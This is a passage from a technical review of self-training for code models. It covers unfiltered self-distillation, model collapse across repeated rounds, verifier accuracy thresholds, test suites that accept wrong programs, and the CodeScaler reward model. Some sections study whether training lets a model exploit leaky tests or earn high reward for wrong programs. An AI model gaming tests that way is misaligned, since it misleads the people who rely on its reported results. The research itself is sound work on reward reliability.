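| Step and token | Original | At temperature 1.6 | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: `% 4` | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| First: each of the other three | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Third: line break | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Third: `and` | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Third: each of the other two | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |

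The first step becomes safer because the stray tokens disappear. At the third step, both plausible choices remain, and the less likely one becomes more probable. A model that learned these probabilities exactly would produce `and` about 35% of the time at the final test settings, compared with 21% for the original model at its recommended settings.

Zhang and colleagues call the first kind of step a lock and the second a fork. A low temperature works well at locks, where one token is clearly right, but limits the choice at forks. They argue that training on samples made this way removes unlikely tokens at locks while keeping useful alternatives at forks. The model can then use a higher temperature with less risk of a stray token breaking the program.

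In the small example, raising the original model's temperature would do the same thing. But with a real vocabulary and a long program, one temperature has to suit thousands of very different steps. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on the original model, and its pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%.

Another experiment tested whether the training programs needed to be good. Raising the sampling temperature to 2.0 and removing the cutoffs turned many answers into gibberish, and about 62% contained no extractable code. After training on these answers, the model still reached 48.1%, a gain of 5.7 points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from changes in token probabilities, not from learning correct solutions. This makes the result less surprising, because the improvement did not require separating correct programs from incorrect ones.

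The method still relied on some outside information, since people had written the contest problems and Zhang and colleagues used different sampling settings for each model. In their temperature searches, they reported the training checkpoints that scored best on LiveCodeBench itself, so part of those gains may come from this selection. Some smaller models also got worse at other tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a version of HumanEval for shell commands. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on mathematics problems from AIME 2024, often because it wrote code instead of a final number.

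### Repeating the unfiltered round

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPECTRUM*, ran five rounds of unfiltered training on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, using 291 short exercises from MBPP. In each round the model wrote 16 answers per exercise and trained on all 4,656, including duplicates and failures. The researchers then tested it on 500 other MBPP exercises, with 64 samples for each.

| | Start | After five rounds of ordinary sampling | After five rounds with SPECTRUM |
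|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 37.9% | 41.5% | 40.3% |
| pass@64 | 72.0% | 70.4% | 72.6% |
| Different correct programs per exercise | 12.8 | 8.5 | 11.5 |

With ordinary sampling, accuracy rose but the variety of correct programs fell by a third. Long and colleagues removed formatting and, where it was safe, the names of local variables, then counted two programs as different if their structure still differed. This method can count two versions of one algorithm separately, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost whole approaches. But pass@64 also fell slightly, which suggests that the model lost some useful alternatives.

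Pass@k alone can't reveal this kind of narrowing. If half of a model's answers are correct, pass@k is the same whether the correct ones are all the same program or a hundred different programs. A developer could therefore see stable or rising scores while the next training set becomes less varied.

The SPECTRUM method is designed to preserve variety. Before each round, it uses 50 reference solutions to find the directions in some of the model's internal signals that matter most for predicting those solutions. It weakens the other directions while the model writes the training data, then restores the original weights for training. This kept 90% of the starting variety, but pass@1 was about one point lower. The reference solutions are trusted examples, but the researchers didn't use them to check the generated programs.

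Long and colleagues also ran five rounds with high-temperature settings close to those from the Qwen3-30B experiment, and pass@1 fell by 1.85 points. This wasn't a full repeat of that experiment, because the model was much smaller and the final test used different cutoffs. Each five-round method also had only one training run. Still, the drop is a reason not to assume that a gain from one round will continue.

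### Repeated self-training on general text

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) found a much gentler decline in OLMo-2, a family of open language models. In each of three rounds, models with 7 and 13 billion parameters generated a billion tokens of general text and then trained on them. They generated each text either with no prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

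Average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by 0.9 to 2.2 points. For example, the smaller model's average fell from 59.9% to 58.6% when it wrote without being given an opening. Choosing text by perplexity made no clear difference. After one round, the averages with three perplexity filters ranged from 59.5% to 59.9%, so none beat the original model.

Nakamura and colleagues also trained the models on a billion tokens from the original training collections. One of these runs raised the smaller model's average to 60.6%. Two such runs left the larger model at about its starting level of 65.3%, whereas one round on its own text lowered it to 64.5%. This suggests that the generated text caused the decline, not the extra training. The size of the effect is less certain. The reported perplexity is exactly the same for both of the smaller model's runs on original data, which may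 be an error.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement depends on human design, such as well-chosen prompts and filters. The Qwen3-30B result partly fits this conclusion, since the training used human-written problems and tuned sampling settings. But it shows that the design doesn't have to include a check on the answers.

### Possible reasons for the different results

All the runs in this table trained without a gate, apart from the removal of empty and one-line answers in the second.

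| Study | Models | Training data per round | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 1.1B to 7B | 5,000 programs | 5 | HumanEval+ down 10 to 33 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4B to 30B | About 10,000 contest solutions | 1 | LiveCodeBench up 2 to 13 points |
| Long and colleagues | 1.5B | 4,656 answers to exercises | 5 | MBPP up 3.5 points, less variety |
| Nakamura and colleagues | 7B and 13B | 1 billion tokens of text | 3 | Average down 1 to 2 points |

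The number of rounds can't explain the whole contrast, because Song and colleagues' models lost accuracy in the first round, when Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 37.2% to 26.2% without a gate. Model size isn't enough to explain it either, because Long and colleagues used a model of the same size from the same family and its accuracy rose. Theirs was the version trained to follow instructions, which may have made its answers better training data.

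The generated programs probably differed between the studies too. Zhang et al. and Long et al. asked for solutions to problems similar to those in the final tests. In the study with gates, only 6% of a sample of SantaCoder's first-round programs ran without an error, and another 49% failed because they tried to import something that wasn't available. This suggests that many resembled parts of larger software projects. Training on such programs could make a model worse at short exercises even without collapse.

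Another possible cause is how strongly each round changed the model. Long and colleagues went through the data once and trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). Song and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps on 5,000 programs. Without a gate, Qwen2.5-Coder's training loss was between 0.03 and 0.05 from the second round on. If this is the usual average per token, the model gave a typical token in its training programs a probability of about 0.96. Such a low loss could mean that the model was memorising the programs or that they were very repetitive. In *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* (2024), GPT-2, an older model, collapsed into repetition after training long enough on its own output, and the learning rate strongly affected how soon it collapsed.

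The same retraining loop may also have two opposing effects. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, distinguish between removing noise and forgetting useful signal. The self-distillation results are consistent with this distinction. Removing stray tokens could help quickly, while losing rare but correct programs could do more harm over many rounds. However, the paper analyzes linear regression and doesn't predict when a code model would start to decline.

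No controlled comparison has shown which of these differences matters most. Researchers could keep the model and problems fixed and change only the sampling settings, the amount of training or the number of rounds. A run on human-written code with the same settings, which Song and colleagues did not report, would show how much damage came from the training itself.

### The loop through public repositories

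Public repositories differ from all of these experiments. AI-written code accumulates alongside a large body of human-written code, and people edit, test and reject some of the AI-written code before publication. Replacing all the training data with 5,000 programs from one model is a much harsher test.

Song and colleagues worry that this filtering will weaken, because AI tools can write code faster than people can review it and more projects now use AI to review changes. Shared mistakes and hidden security flaws could then reach the repository more easily.

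Many models learn from the same public data, so one company's mistakes can reach another company's model. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) treats this like the spread of a disease, in which contaminated data affects models that then contaminate more data. It cites a projection that up to 74% of new web pages may contain text that AI wrote or changed. That figure is for the web in general and is weak evidence of the share in code repositories.

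*Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security. In ten of them, researchers trained a model on text or code generated by other language models, but none of the ten discussed the risk of model collapse.

Keeping the human-written code protects against forgetting, but it doesn't remove new mistakes. Suppose a collection has 1,000 human-written leap-year functions, of which 10% leave out the century rule. Models then add another 1,000, of which 70% leave it out. All the human-written functions are still there, but the share of the whole collection with the mistake has risen from 10% to 40%.

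## How much outside checking is needed

An outside check is any evidence of correctness that doesn't come from the model being trained, such as human-written tests, a reference solution or another model's verdict. Outside checks cost money and are sometimes wrong, so a developer has to decide how accurate they must be and how many to pay for.

### How accurate a filter has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, prove that an imperfect verifier can be good enough. In their setting, a model labels data and gets a share p of the labels wrong. A verifier keeps each correct label with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ, and a new model trains on what is left. The outcome depends on whether p is below a breakdown point:

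$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if p is below the breakdown point p* and perfectly wrong if p is above it. Being below p* means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering. In the leap-year example, 70% of the programs are wrong, so the filter needs a breakdown point above 0.7.

| Filter | Correct programs kept | Wrong programs kept | p* | Correct share after filtering |
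|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 30% |
| Weak | 80% | 40% | 0.67 | 46% |
| Better | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 63% |
| Oracle | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 100% |

The weak filter is twice as likely to keep a correct program as a wrong one, but it still fails because the model makes so many mistakes.

The all-or-nothing result depends on strong assumptions: there are only two possible labels, the new model is a simple linear classifier, and the verifier's decisions on different examples are independent. In a less idealised test, Feng and colleagues trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of matrices, and it was right 20.2% of the time. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the original, but the new model did better when the answers were filtered, even though the filter let through about half of the wrong ones.

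Reinforcement learning has a weaker requirement. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that under GRPO the direction of learning depends on

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts and FPR is the share of wrong ones. Accuracy rises if J is positive and falls if it is negative. A smaller positive J only slows learning down. Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards for Python tasks, and the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model changed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

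The weak filter in the table has a J of 0.4, so it should work for reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible because the theorem about filtering covers one round, while reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the improved model. If each new model matched its filtered data exactly, the weak filter would double the odds of a correct program every round, raising the share of correct programs from 30% to 46% and then to 63%.

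Repetition doesn't help if J is negative. In the median example, a majority vote accepts none of the three correct programs but six of the seven wrong ones, which gives a J of −0.86. A verifier whose J is positive on average can therefore still reinforce errors on problems where most samples share a bug.

### Whether a model can be its own verifier

Self-checking can work if a model is better at recognising good answers than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

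$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = A(f_g) - A(f)$$

A(f) is the accuracy of model f's answers, and A(f_g) is their accuracy after verifier g has filtered them. When f and g are the same model, the gap, A(f_g) − A(f), measures how much the model could gain from its own judgement. The gap is 33 percentage points for the better filter in the leap-year example and −30 points for choosing the majority in the median example.

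Song, Zhang and colleagues had models write 128 answers to each question and judge each one, then measured the gap in accuracy between the answers a model favoured and all its answers. On mathematics problems, the gap was zero or negative for the smallest models with almost every way of asking for a judgement. It tended to grow with pre-training compute, once the researchers adjusted for how much room each model had to improve. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point at every model size, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

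A check that is easy in principle can still be too hard for a model. Anyone can check a completed 4-by-4 Sudoku by looking for repeated numbers, but only the largest models benefited from checking their own solutions. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 points from checking, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing.

The gap also fell to almost zero within two or three rounds when Song, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly trained models on mathematics answers that the models themselves had approved. The researchers did not test code, where running a program adds information that a model's judgement alone doesn't have.

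Some evidence suggests that judging code can improve separately from writing it. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) left the program-repair model unchanged and replaced its verifier with a better-trained one. The share of problems solved rose from 31.9% to 36.5%.

A stronger model isn't automatically a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries, then had Llama-2 and Llama-3 each select the best ones for training. Llama-3 wrote better summaries, but its selection worked about as well as random selection. Llama-2's selection worked better, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy to learn.

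Tools can make a model's judgement more reliable. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) gave extra votes to answers that a model had checked by running code. This worked better than plain majority voting in mathematics, although the checks were only about 73% accurate. Giving checked answers more weight also worked better than discarding the rest. The researchers did not test the method on writing programs.

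### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Even trusted tests accept some wrong programs, as the enlarged HumanEval suite showed in 2023, and the problem is worse on harder tasks. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of tests for contest problems with verdicts based on the contests' official tests. One set came from TACO, the collection that ConSelf used. The other, the paper's own HardTests, uses programs to generate large or unusual inputs and takes the expected outputs from human-written solutions. The table shows, for each set, the share of accepted programs that were correct.

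| Programs written by | Tests | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TACO | 96.4% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HardTests | 95.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 99.8% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o | HardTests | 99.2% | 82.4% |

Many wrong programs gave the right answers but were too slow, which small inputs don't reveal. The figures are also low because the smaller model rarely solves hard problems. Suppose 1% of its programs are correct, and a test suite accepts 90% of the correct programs and 5% of the wrong ones. Only about 15% of the accepted programs would then be correct, even though the suite rejects 95% of the wrong ones.

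ConSelf used TACO's tests to measure how entropy correlates with correctness, so some of the programs it counted as correct on the hardest problems were probably wrong.

Tests written by professional developers have similar gaps. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software issues that uses each project's own tests to check whether an AI agent's fix works. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write subtly wrong fixes that passed these tests, then to add tests that caught them. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, a program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 fixes without the conversion passed. Language models were also used to help identify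 which fixes were wrong, so a few rejections may be mistaken.

Formal verification doesn't leave such gaps in coverage. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) used a program verifier as the main source of reward and raised accuracy on DafnyBench, a benchmark of verified programs, from 66.1% to 93.5%. Even so, its reward included a separate integrity audit that could overrule the verifier.

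### How much harm imperfect rewards do

Training tolerates a good deal of random error in test results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP and sometimes reversed every test result for the group of samples generated for a problem. They made a new random choice each time the problem came up. The final score stayed within one point of error-free training when up to 20% of the groups were reversed. It was about two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%.

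Errors from a real judge did more damage. The best score was 70.4% when a 4-billion-parameter model predicted the test results, 87.1% when a 30-billion-parameter model predicted them, and 90.0% when the tests were actually run. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once, and the judges differed in how often they were wrong and what they got wrong.

Gaps in a test suite are also systematic, because the same wrong program passes every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors can slow training or cause it to plateau or collapse, depending on the type of error.

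On short exercises, though, weak tests did little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP problems. One set of runs was rewarded with the original tests and another with the extra tests from MBPP+. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the extra rewards went to programs with real bugs. Yet on new problems, the models trained with the MBPP+ tests scored only 0.2 points higher, with an upper bound of 0.75 points.

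The share of wrongly rewarded programs also didn't grow over 400 steps. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, so Zhang concludes that training probably selected existing errors and didn't teach the model to exploit the tests. Longer training or a more capable model could change this.

He, Choi and colleagues found a larger difference on contest problems. They trained Qwen3-4B on the same 5,000 or so problems using either TACO's tests or HardTests, then evaluated it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems. Pass@1 fell from 38.5% to 37.0% with TACO's tests and rose to 39.4% with HardTests. Pass@10 rose from 56.2% to 64.8% with HardTests. The pass@1 differences are small for 105 problems, but test quality plausibly matters more on hard problems, where a larger share of the accepted programs are wrong.

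### CodeScaler: a reward model in place of tests

A developer can also use trusted tests once to train a reward model, then use that model on problems without tests. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CODESCALER*, began with DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 programming problems with verified tests. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on it with ordinary reinforcement learning and saved the programs it wrote along the way. Programs that passed every test became positive examples, and those that failed any test became negative ones. The reward model, CodeScaler, learned to score the positive example higher by minimising

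$$-\log \sigma\big(r(c^+) - r(c^-)\big)$$

where r is its score, c⁺ is the correct program and c⁻ the wrong one. Zhu and colleagues also used correct-looking programs for unrelated problems as negative examples, so that CodeScaler would learn to check whether a program fits its problem.

They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base with CodeScaler's scores as the reward. A response got a reward of zero unless it contained a single, syntactically valid block of code. The last column averages results on LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and Codeforces problems.

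| Reward | Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 24.96% |
| Real tests | 24,000 | 37.01% |
| CodeScaler | 24,000 | 38.56% |
| CodeScaler | 44,000 | 39.60% |

The final model gained 14.64 points over the base model. Only the final training run used no test cases, although Zhu and colleagues describe the whole gain as an improvement without them. CodeScaler learned what a correct program looks like from DeepCoder's tests, so its outside information comes from 24,000 tested problems. Ordinary training on those tests gave 12.05 of the 14.64 points. Using CodeScaler on the same problems added 1.55, and 20,000 new problems written by a language model added 1.04.

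The quality of the original tests mattered. Zhu and colleagues trained another reward model on programs labelled using KodCode, a dataset with machine-written tests. Reinforcement learning with that model gave lower scores on all three benchmarks they compared, including 11.6% rather than 16.0% on Codeforces problems.

CodeScaler scored the correct program above the wrong one in 87.9% of random pairs. This figure may be optimistic, because the pairs came from the same kind of training run on DeepCoder as CodeScaler's own training examples. A reward model also isn't trained to penalise bugs that its training tests missed. As the coding model improves, it may produce new kinds of wrong program that score well. In the 44,000-problem experiment, training collapsed with one existing reward model, and performance steadily declined with another.

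### How many trusted answers are enough

These studies don't point to a single amount of outside checking, because the effect of a few labels depends on how they are used. Ten labelled problems were enough to recalibrate ZeroCoder's selector and bring its results close to those from training on trusted answers. In the five-round retraining study, 250 verified programs per round did not stop the decline. That study also checked that every program compiled, but this did not test the property that mattered.

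Labels can also guide training on unlabelled problems. *TraPO* (2025) reports results close to those of fully supervised training with only 10% of the labels, although for reasoning tasks rather than code.

The choice of problems to label may matter as much as the number of labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that removing the wrong votes prevented the usual decline when training on majority votes. Developers can't remove every wrong vote without knowing all the answers, so in practice they have to find the problems where a label is most likely to correct a mistake.

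Some of the labels should go to randomly chosen problems on which the samples agree, because labelling only the problems with the most disagreement would miss bugs that all the samples share.

### What a trainer can monitor

The most direct measure is accuracy on a small trusted set that isn't used in training. Its main weakness is noise. If a model solves 40 of 100 problems in one attempt each, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 50%, so a drop of several points could easily go unnoticed. Plesner and colleagues evaluated several runs per setting on the same 90 problems, and their interval for the effect of 20% reward error still ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A trusted set also misses any fault that its tests don't cover, such as a security flaw. If the developer uses the trusted set to choose settings or decide when to stop training, its score becomes too optimistic,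 and the final evaluation needs a second set.

A gap between the proxy reward and trusted accuracy can show that training is optimising the wrong thing. Both numbers should come from the same problems, or a difference in difficulty could look like a faulty reward. Changes in the gap are more informative than its size. In Zhang's experiment, the reward was inflated throughout with little effect on new problems, whereas in the majority-vote runs by He and colleagues, the reward kept rising as accuracy fell. The gap cannot show mistakes that both the reward and the trusted tests accept.

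Pass@k shows whether the model is losing solutions it used to find occasionally. When Song, Zhang and colleagues repeated self-training, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so measuring only pass@1 would have missed the loss. Pass@1 can also fall without a loss at large k. At 40% reward error, Plesner and colleagues' model fell from 81.4% to 75.6% on pass@1, while its pass@16 matched the score from training without errors.

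Weak tests distort pass@k more than pass@1, because every extra attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but each of its wrong programs has an independent 5% chance of passing the tests. Pass@1 would be 5%, and pass@16 would be 56%.

Output variety is the only one of these measures that needs no trusted answers. A developer can track how many different behaviours the samples show, or what share of them give the most common output, and this can give an early warning. In one of He and colleagues' single-problem runs, the most common answer's share of the samples had already tripled by the tenth step.

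But the same rise would occur if the most common answer were correct. Rad and colleagues also predict that GRPO concentrates on one type of correct solution even when the rewards are perfect, so falling variety doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Rising variety isn't always good either, since it may mean the output is becoming random, which is why ERPO caps entropy. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to check some of the programs against trusted answers, including some on which all the samples agree.
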